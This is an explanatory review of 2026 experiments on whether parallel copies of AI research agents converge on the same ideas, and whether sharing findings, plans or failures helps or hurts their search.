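Entropy would be 3.46 bits if eleven families were equally popular, but nine copies can't cover eleven families. For a team that has narrowed to three families, it is at most 1.58 bits. In the team without suggestions, entropy fell quickly as the copies concentrated on a few families such as self-training. The suggestions prevented this in the other team. The families are broad, though, so two copies in the same family may still be testing quite different methods.

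The copies could read each other's results on the forum, so the fall in entropy could reflect imitation or a shared prior. A trial during the system's development points to a shared prior. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began, when there were no scores from other copies to imitate, and this pool also leaned heavily towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the lean but didn't remove it.

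Copies that worked from the pool also did much worse than copies given vague directions. The pool lacked variety, and many of its ideas sounded sensible but did not work. Copies committed to these ideas in advance wasted time they would otherwise have spent on something else.

### Starting from human researchers' ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project in which teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to train a small model out of one fault, such as deception or sycophancy. The copies shared a forum and a leaderboard, and they started from the same literature survey, written by other agents. In this project, 98% of the methods for curing sycophancy used one published technique.

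Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had published on these faults. They then ran 30 searches that each started from one human idea and 30 in which the copies chose their own direction. The two sets of searches did about equally well.

We can learn little about variety from that comparison, because all five copies in a team received the same idea. A smaller experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, varied the number of ideas. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea that all five copies shared, and seven got five ideas, one per copy. Chen and colleagues sorted the resulting methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of eleven consecutive methods at a time.

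Teams given five different ideas began at 1.9 bits of entropy, compared with 1.5 for teams given a shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per copy. In the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. Eleven methods have an entropy of 0.44 bits when ten belong to one family and one to another, so a typical team was working almost entirely within a single family. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the final scores did not differ reliably.

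### Do the two experiments conflict?

The April and August results conflict less than they first appear to. The suggestions in April produced lasting variety. In August the variety disappeared almost at once, so the results don't show how lasting variety would have affected those teams' scores.

The instructions may explain part of the difference. The April copies received a direction and had to invent their own methods within it, while the August copies received a complete method and were told to implement it faithfully, improve it, and switch if another approach clearly did better. An August copy could follow these instructions exactly and still be working on the approach favoured on the leaderboard by its fifth attempt.

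The August copies also worked on well-studied faults, and their choices followed the literature. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but they favoured other techniques for other faults. Their shared prior seems to have been a common view of what the literature recommends for each problem, more than a general preference for one technique.

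Human researchers read much of the same literature, so their ideas may not have added much variety. AI judges gave the human ideas on sycophancy a novelty score of 36 out of 100, and those on power seeking 41. The copies' winning methods scored 39 and 42. For deception, the best human idea and the copies' best method both worked mainly by training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

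Still, the August jailbreak experiment had seven teams of each kind, while the April experiment had only one of each. If the April gap was mostly luck, the August experiment gives a better estimate of how much different starting points help. To find out, someone would have to repeat the April experiment several times and include teams whose copies all receive the same good suggestion.

Some of the convergence in August was probably sensible. For jailbreaks and for a fault called concealing uncertainty, the copies began with one family of methods and switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it scored better. The copies shared a leaderboard, so it is hard to tell how much each was responding to its own results and how much to results from other copies.

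### Agreement before any contact

Copies of one model can make the same choices before they have seen any of each other's work to imitate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and their context, so they tend to do the same thing when all three are the same.

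Agents that choose the same project can waste more effort than agents that choose the same branch name. Anthropic asked another group of agents to work together while each built something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Although the agents could talk to each other, those on similar projects still ran into similar failures.

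In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the same kind of agreement in a long research project. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 had 104 hours to train a raw language model with four billion parameters into a capable general one. The model they trained scored 67.3 on a set of six tasks, compared with 66.5 for the version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

Within the first hour, all four copies chose the same public collection of worked reasoning examples as their main source of data. It supplied between 76% and 87% of the public data in each copy's first mixture. Over the whole project, the copies looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets and used 27. None of them compared this collection with another source under equal conditions.

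The copies could read each other's files from the start, and did so 37 times in the first 15.8 hours. But in that time they didn't write each other notes or exchange trained models. So a shared prior is the more likely explanation for the choice they made in the first hour, though one copy may have looked at another's plans.

A larger study, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), removes that doubt. In it, groups of 300 agents wrote research proposals in four areas of computer science, using only papers published through 2025. A language model summarized each proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Idea diversity is the share of these parts that don't match those of any similar proposal in the group, with more weight on parts that rarely match. The table shows the average over the four areas for two of the six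 models. Papers that human researchers published in 2026 score 86% on the same measure.

| What the agents get | Qwen3.8-27B | K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Only the research area | 33% | 53% |
| An assigned topic | 67% | 80% |
| An assigned topic, and a look at others' proposals | 69% | 81% |

The agents in the first row had no contact with each other, so the similarities among their proposals came from the model, the prompt and the library of papers. Assigning topics raised diversity far more than anything else Zhong and colleagues tried. Human researchers produced more varied ideas than any group of agents, even though researchers constantly read each other's work.

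### Once copies can see each other's work

The last row of the table shows the effect of contact between agents. In those groups, half of the agents wrote their proposals first, and the other half could look these up before writing their own. Diversity stayed about the same. But the earlier proposals carried no scores and were labeled as unvalidated. Agents could therefore learn what their colleagues had proposed but not which proposals had succeeded, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents copy successful solutions.

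The agents in *Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes** did see scores.

Groups of agents tried to improve a program that trains a very small language model under strict limits on its size and training time. In most groups, the agents could read a shared record of earlier trials and their results. Ning and colleagues clustered the agents' written hypotheses by wording and converted the entropy of the clusters into an effective number of ideas. This number is ten when ten ideas are equally common, and lower when one of the ten dominates.

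| Who proposed the 200 trials | Effective number of ideas | Share of the most common idea |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents with different roles, shared record | 134.8 | 3.5% |
| Ten agents with different roles, no shared record | 121.7 | 2.5% |
| One generalist agent | 61.9 | 17.5% |
| Ten agents with identical prompts, shared record | 41.1 | 12.0% |

In an earlier version of the system, agents with roles produced 74.1 ideas and a single generalist produced 39.3. Those figures cover only 91 trials, so they are not comparable with the 41.1 for identical agents over 200 trials.

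Ten identical agents produced fewer different ideas in total than one agent working alone. This is probably because a single agent sees the result of its last trial before it proposes the next, while ten agents that read the same record at the same time may all propose the same next step. Of the identical agents' 200 proposals, 135 were for ideas that more than one agent proposed, compared with 19 for the agents with roles.

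Removing the shared record slightly reduced variety among the agents with roles. If imitation through the record had been the main cause of crowding, variety should have increased. This is evidence against imitation in this case, but an agent assigned to data compression has little reason to copy a colleague who works on the learning schedule. Testing identical agents without a record would have been more informative, but Ning and colleagues did not do this. The roles also guarantee some of the difference, since agents with different subjects will use different words.

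The agents with roles found a better program than the identical ones. They reduced the error measure from 1.0810 to 1.0731, while the identical agents reduced it to 1.0745. Each result comes from a single run. Agents given the same prompt can still learn to specialize, as those in Anthropic's bug-finding swarm did.

In the Athanor project, contact made the copies' work more alike. After 15.8 hours, the operator told them that only the team's best model would count. The first copy to fetch another's model did so 56 seconds later. Of the 32 models the team tested after hour 84, 28 contained training by all four copies. By the fourth day, the copies were all refining variants of one model. They had agreed on the data before sharing anything, and sharing then merged their remaining separate approaches.

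Discussion can also make a group settle on what its members already have in common. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the better one. With most models, the majority chose the better option in 17% to 36% of cases, while a single agent with all the facts chose it nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose it in about 85% of cases.

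This resembles human groups, in which people often don't mention what only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree. In March's terms, some members hold the correct belief, but it never becomes part of the organizational code. Giving such agents different information would not be enough, because they also have to report it and stand by it.

### Did the copies miss better ideas?

One of the four Athanor copies noticed the problem on its own. At hour 36, Agent 3 wrote that every model the team had trained used the same collection of data, and it started a new line of models from other sources. Ten hours later, the new line had stalled at a score of about 55, while the team's best model was near 62. Mixing the two lowered the score on logic puzzles, so Agent 3 abandoned the new line. The team also dropped a second alternative, which used shorter examples.

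These failures don't show that the original choice was the best one. Agent 3's original line had scored about 50 after its first ten hours, less than the new line reached in the same time. The new line benefited from everything Agent 3 had learned by then, but it was competing with a model that four copies had been improving for almost two days. This is much like Levinthal and March's success trap.

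Some evidence suggests that more variety would have helped the team. Agent 4 averaged two equally good models from different lines of training and got a model that scored about 2.7 points higher than either. It advised the other agents to keep their lines different. The team's best score reached 60 within the first day and rose by only about seven points in the next three days. Zhou and colleagues suggest that progress slowed partly because every model the copies were combining descended from the same choice of data. They ran only one such project, so they can't say how a more varied team would have done.

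Chen and colleagues found no link between variety and results across their ten faults. The variety of ideas declined only slightly while scores kept rising. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search, but searches of any kind tend to make their easiest gains first, so this doesn't show that variety produced those early gains.

Unusual ideas are not better on average. Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate proposals and published papers without knowing which were which. The agents' proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for the others. But as in March's model of competition for first place, a set of ideas that is worse on average but more varied can still contain the best one.

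In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues repeated the searches on sycophancy and power seeking, but let copies test a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. The novelty of the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the scores the copies were trying to raise, the new winner beat the old one for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking.

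So the original team had missed at least one higher-scoring method for reducing sycophancy, though it is less clear whether that method worked better outside the search. In longer simulated conversations not used in the search, the surprising method did much better than the usual one against power seeking but worse against sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

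## Do research copies do better when they share findings or when they work apart?

Copies of one model often choose the same ideas before any contact, so keeping them apart does not guarantee variety. In most 2026 comparisons, copies that shared findings did at least as well as copies that worked apart, but the size of the advantage depended on what they shared.

A copy can share its best solution, its failed attempts or its plans. The agents in Lazer and Friedman's model share only solutions and their scores. A report of a failure rules out one option and leaves the rest open. Sharing a plan lets the other copies choose something else before anyone has spent time on the planned work.

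### Sharing everything and sharing nothing

Gao and colleagues compared several ways of organizing agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, the agents tried to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. In each experiment, an agent changed the program, ran it and measured the loss, which here is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of new text. Lower is better, and the original program scored 0.998.

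The full system has three analysts, which study past results and propose experiments, and six experimenters, which run them. All nine use the shared notes and forum, divide themselves into teams and regroup when progress stalls. The table compares this system with reduced versions of it and with a single agent.

| Arrangement | Experiments | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71 | 0.9777 |
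| Shared program and results, no discussion | 50 | 0.9814 |
| Everything shared, teams fixed in advance | 71 | 0.9833 |
| Six independent agents | 50 in total | 0.9833 |
| One agent | 50 | 0.9790 |
| One agent | 83 | 0.9773 |

The full system had reached 0.9777 by about its 45th experiment, so its longer run doesn't explain its lead over the independent agents. A more important difference is that the independent agents had only about eight experiments each. Five of the six made the same first improvement, halving the amount of text the program processes before each update. They found it within two experiments, which left each about six to find anything else. The agents that got further ended up with incompatible programs, so their gains couldn't be combined.

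One agent that ran all 50 experiments itself did better than the six independent agents and better than the team without discussion. It ended at 0.9790, within the range of three runs of the full system (0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795). Sharing seems mainly to have made up for dividing the experiments among the agents, because it let each agent build on all the earlier results again. The team could also work faster by running several experiments at once. With four graphics processors instead of one, the average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes to 4.4.

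The team did have an advantage later in the search. Gao and colleagues started both the team and a single agent from the team's best program, with the same list of dead ends. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730. The single agent found none in 100 and never proposed the change that gave the team its first gain. This compares only one run of each, but one would not expect a group that had converged prematurely to keep finding improvements.

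The system's rules may have prevented that. When an analyst proposes two experiments, the experiments must go in different directions, and at least one must be a bold change unless the analyst explains publicly why they have none to propose. Lazer and Friedman's agents have no such rules.

How the agents divided the work mattered about as much as whether they shared results. A team that shared everything but could not change its predefined groups did no better than the independent agents. When Gao and colleagues instead used fixed groups that the full system had formed itself, the loss was 0.9794. Rerunning the same program typically changes the loss by about 0.0007, so the gap between 0.9833 and 0.9794 is probably real, though each figure comes from one run.

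Three biomedical tasks, scored so that higher is better, show that sharing a best program can also do harm.

| Task | Independent agents | Shared program and results, no discussion | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a molecule blocks a heart channel | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Predict how strongly a drug binds to blood proteins | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |
| Predict which cells a signalling molecule acts on | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |

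Agents that shared a program and results but could not discuss them did worse than independent agents on two of these tasks and far better on the third. Teams that could also discuss them did best on all three. Most of these results also come from single runs. When Gao and colleagues repeated the full system on the heart-channel task, it averaged 0.853, the same score the independent agents got in their one run.

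### Passing on only the winner

Copies can also get stuck when they work apart. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, gave eight identical agents the same programming contest problem and let each work alone. Their best scores ranged from 68 to 100, and the weaker runs did not catch up even after much more computation.

To see why, Cai and colleagues had a language model describe what each submitted program did, then judge which of two programs was closer in approach to a third. They turned these judgments into a map, on which the eight runs fell into five groups. Each run mostly stayed in the region where it had settled, which matters more than the exact number of groups, because the grouping method takes that number as an input. On a scheduling task, by contrast, the groups overlapped and runs moved freely between them.

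Random sampling was thus enough to spread identical agents over several approaches, but in Wildcat Wells it was not enough to spread agents that all started at the centre of the map. Cai and colleagues suspect that runs differ most when a task is at the limit of a model's ability. They tested this on logic puzzles of increasing size and found that results varied most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver. On very easy and very hard puzzles, the runs ended up alike.

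Their method uses this variation. It works as follows.

1. Four agents start from nothing and work separately, each with about 6% of the total budget.
2. The program keeps the agent with the highest score and drops the other three. The winner continues alone until the group has spent a third of the budget.
3. The program copies the winner's files to four agents with empty chat histories, which again work separately with about 6% each.
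4. The winner of this round continues alone until two-thirds of the budget is gone. The program then repeats the third step, and the last winner spends what remains.

The three rounds use about 72% of the budget, and 54% goes to agents whose work the program discards. The method still produced the highest average score on 12 of 13 tasks. On a scale where 0 is the worst run on a task and 1 is the best, it averaged 0.78. A single agent with the same budget averaged 0.47, and the best of four independent agents, each with a quarter of the budget, averaged 0.54. The exception was a code-breaking task, on which a single agent solved about 155 of 200 cases and the method solved about 145.

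Clearing the chat history helped nearly as much as splitting the work. On 11 of the tasks, a single agent averaged 0.45. Clearing its history now and then raised the average to 0.55, splitting the work four ways without clearing raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. A single agent has nobody to imitate, so its own earlier reasoning must have kept it on the same approach. Bernstein and colleagues' players behaved similarly when they could reload their best route with one click.

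In one run on a packing problem, three of the four agents with cleared histories kept the approach they had inherited. The fourth switched to a different one in its first submission, won the round and led the run to a better final score than a typical single agent achieved. Cai and colleagues told half of the agents in each round to try a different approach, but across 178 rounds the agents told to do so won no more often than the others.

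The four agents in a round are like members of Lazer and Friedman's full network who compare solutions only at long intervals. The results show that this occasional sharing works better than complete isolation, but not that it works better than constant sharing, because Cai and colleagues never let the agents in a round read each other's work.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four agents that communicate with four that don't, on some of the same tasks. On one contest problem, the communicating agents were 13% ahead after the same spending, and on another they were slightly behind. Communication did not stop progress from levelling off. When the agents kept their histories, 30 more proposals per agent raised the score by only 1.4%. With histories cleared from time to time, the communicating team ended 15% above the separate agents on the first problem. On the language-model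 training task that Gao and colleagues also used, four separate agents did no better than one.

### Working apart first

In the worked example of Lazer and Friedman's model, the three agents did better by searching separately for a few rounds before they compared solutions. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested a similar sequence with language models. In their parallel search, a model repeatedly tries to improve the same starting solution without seeing its other attempts. In their sequential search, each prompt includes some of the solutions found so far. They ran 12 versions of the sequential search on five tasks, such as packing circles into a square and finding a short route through 100 cities, and gave both kinds of search the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

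On every task, several sequential versions beat parallel search, but no single version was best on all of them. Most versions did better than parallel search on the route problem, but most did worse on circle packing. Sequential search also produced less varied solutions, which generally became more alike as the search went on. The experiments didn't involve agents talking to each other, but a model that reads earlier solutions in its prompt is in much the same position as a copy that reads other copies' solutions.

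More variety did not reliably improve the results. Sakarvadia and colleagues rejected solutions that were too similar to ones already in the pool. This made the solutions more varied on most tasks, but the best score rarely improved and sometimes fell. The quality of the first 15 solutions was a better predictor of a search's final result.

Sakarvadia and colleagues began with parallel search, stopped when it no longer produced better solutions, and gave the 15 best solutions, excluding near-duplicates, to a sequential search. With the same number of tokens, this did better on average than either purely parallel or purely sequential search on all five tasks. Three existing search systems also improved, by 2% to 21%, when they started from the best solution of a parallel stage. But a more varied set of 15 contained weaker solutions and led to worse results. Working apart first seems to have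 helped more by providing a good starting point than by preserving different approaches.

### Sharing results without sharing plans

Gao and colleagues' independent agents had to divide a fixed number of experiments. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a team of ten agents with the best of ten separate agents that work for the same time. The team did better on eight of 12 tasks. On one, which involved classifying the members of a network, the team scored 79.0 and the best separate agent scored 69.1. Team members posted what they had tried and what it scored, with tags such as WIN and FAIL. Because they shared both successes and failures, the comparison can't show which helped their teammates more.

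Even a complete record of results leaves out unfinished work. In a team of ten agents, nine experiments may be under way when the tenth agent chooses its next one.

In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) traced what can follow from this in CORAL, a system whose agents share notes and a log of attempts. Four agents were using a low-level language to rewrite a program that reads XML files. Two of them started from the same version and chose the same missing feature to add. The second submitted it two minutes after the first and got the same score.

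Both agents noticed the overlap and identified the same next step. One posted a note claiming that step to avoid duplicate work. The other had last checked the notes before the claim appeared, and it built the same feature. Within 13 minutes, the pair had built two features twice. The case shows how agents can duplicate work despite shared notes and an explicit claim, but it doesn't show how often they do.

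Old notes can still be valuable. In another CORAL run, an agent read a teammate's note from more than two hours earlier and saw that the team's best program lacked the feature the note described. Adding the feature raised the score from 88.46 to 89.01. Two other agents then added it to their own copies, which did not raise the team's best score further.

Agents that can't see each other's work also duplicate it. In Zhang and colleagues' own system, an adviser reads a summary of all results and gives each worker a different experiment, while the workers see only their own assignment and program. In each of three runs where the researchers withheld the assignments, all three workers added the same feature to the same code. Over six such runs on this task, the workers made 53% to 84% less progress than workers with assignments, and on a second task they made 11% to 46% less.

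Dividing the work in advance also made sharing more reliable in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), where four agents tried to speed up programs for graphics processors. Agents that shared experience but had no distinct roles produced faster programs than agents working apart in five of seven comparisons. In one of the other two, the sharing agents' program was about 13% slower than the independent agents' program. Agents that shared experience and had distinct roles produced the fastest program in all seven.

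However, having one agent hand out the work can make results worse. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, teams with a manager did worse than both ordinary teams and separate agents on three tasks. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Zhang and colleagues' workers also depended on one adviser, yet they did better with its assignments than without. One likely reason is that waiting for instructions uses time but no tokens. In the study of teams, each arrangement got the same amount of time, while Zhang and colleagues gave each the same number of tokens.

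### Searching for many answers

Most of these tasks reward a single best solution. Anthropic compared sharing with separate work on a task that has many right answers, finding security bugs in 15 open-source software projects. In one arrangement, 45 agents had identical instructions and a shared forum. In the other, agents worked independently, and each searched a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned.

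| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Bugs per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents found bugs at a higher rate largely because of where they looked. About half of their bugs were outside the core code that Anthropic had directed the independent agents to. Within the core code, both groups found bugs at a similar rate per token, so the comparison doesn't show that the forum made the agents more efficient. It does suggest that agents with identical instructions can divide up a search through discussion about as well as someone can divide it for them.

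The two arrangements found 275 bugs in total, and only 12 of these were found by both. Premature convergence is less of a danger when searching for bugs, because one agent's discovery doesn't replace another's. The main risk is that agents find the same bug twice.

### Whether the runs were long enough

Lazer and Friedman's poorly connected groups caught up late, but Gao and colleagues' independent agents had no time to do so because they ran about eight experiments each. Zhang and colleagues ran much longer searches and report that keeping workers apart became more valuable as a run went on.

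Their workers tried to reduce the number of cycles, or basic steps, that a simulated processor needs to run a program. The researchers took searches that had already used 100 or 200 million tokens and continued them for another 100 million. Workers that could read all the records and each other's programs ended with programs that needed 5 to 11 more cycles than those of workers that saw only their own. In a full run of one billion tokens, the workers that could read everything reached 1,336 cycles, 224 more than the others' average of 1,112.

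We can't conclude from these figures that the harm grew with time. The shorter tests started from programs that isolated workers had already cut to about 1,200 cycles, whereas workers in the long run could read everything from the start. After a billion tokens, that run had still not reached the 1,218 cycles that an isolated team had achieved with the first 100 million. It may have gone wrong early and never recovered. It was also a single run, and in a rival system whose agents share notes, final results typically varied by more than 100 cycles between runs.

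The harm may also have a different cause from the one in Lazer and Friedman's model. Workers that read everyone's records use up tokens on reading, and language models tend to work less well with very long contexts. The isolated workers could also still learn of their colleagues' discoveries through the adviser's assignments.

However, rankings can reverse over a long run. On four software projects, Zhang and colleagues' system was behind its best rival after a quarter of the tokens and ahead at the end. The system differs from its rivals in many ways besides isolation, so this doesn't show that isolation caused the reversal. On the processor task, early differences between team sizes mostly disappeared. After a quarter of the tokens, teams of 7 workers were 337 cycles behind a single worker, and teams of 15 were 174 behind. At the end, all of them were within six cycles of each other, though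 15 workers had finished in 15 hours and the single worker had needed 98.

### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would give every group the same model, number of agents, starting solution and instructions, and vary only what the agents share. Some groups would share nothing, while others would share only failures, only plans, only the best solution, or all three. The test should also include a single agent with the whole budget, since such an agent did better than several of the teams in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

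No test can give every group the same number of experiments, tokens and hours all at once, because agents that read each other's reports use more tokens per experiment, and agents that wait for each other take longer. Researchers would have to compare the groups separately at equal numbers of experiments, equal tokens and equal hours, and do so at several points in the run, until all the groups had stopped improving.

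They would also need many more runs. The final losses of Gao and colleagues' full system had a standard deviation of about 0.001 over three runs. If other arrangements vary as much, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.001 between two of them would take about 16 runs of each. Detecting a difference as large as the one between the full system and the independent agents would take only a few.

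Most of these experiments also don't compare occasional with constant contact, the comparison that matters most for Lazer and Friedman's prediction. Agents that never communicate are more like the sparse networks that broke into pieces in their simulations. Cai and colleagues' method already includes occasional contact, so someone could test the prediction by comparing it with a version in which the four agents in each round read each other's work throughout, with the same budget and with histories cleared in the same way.
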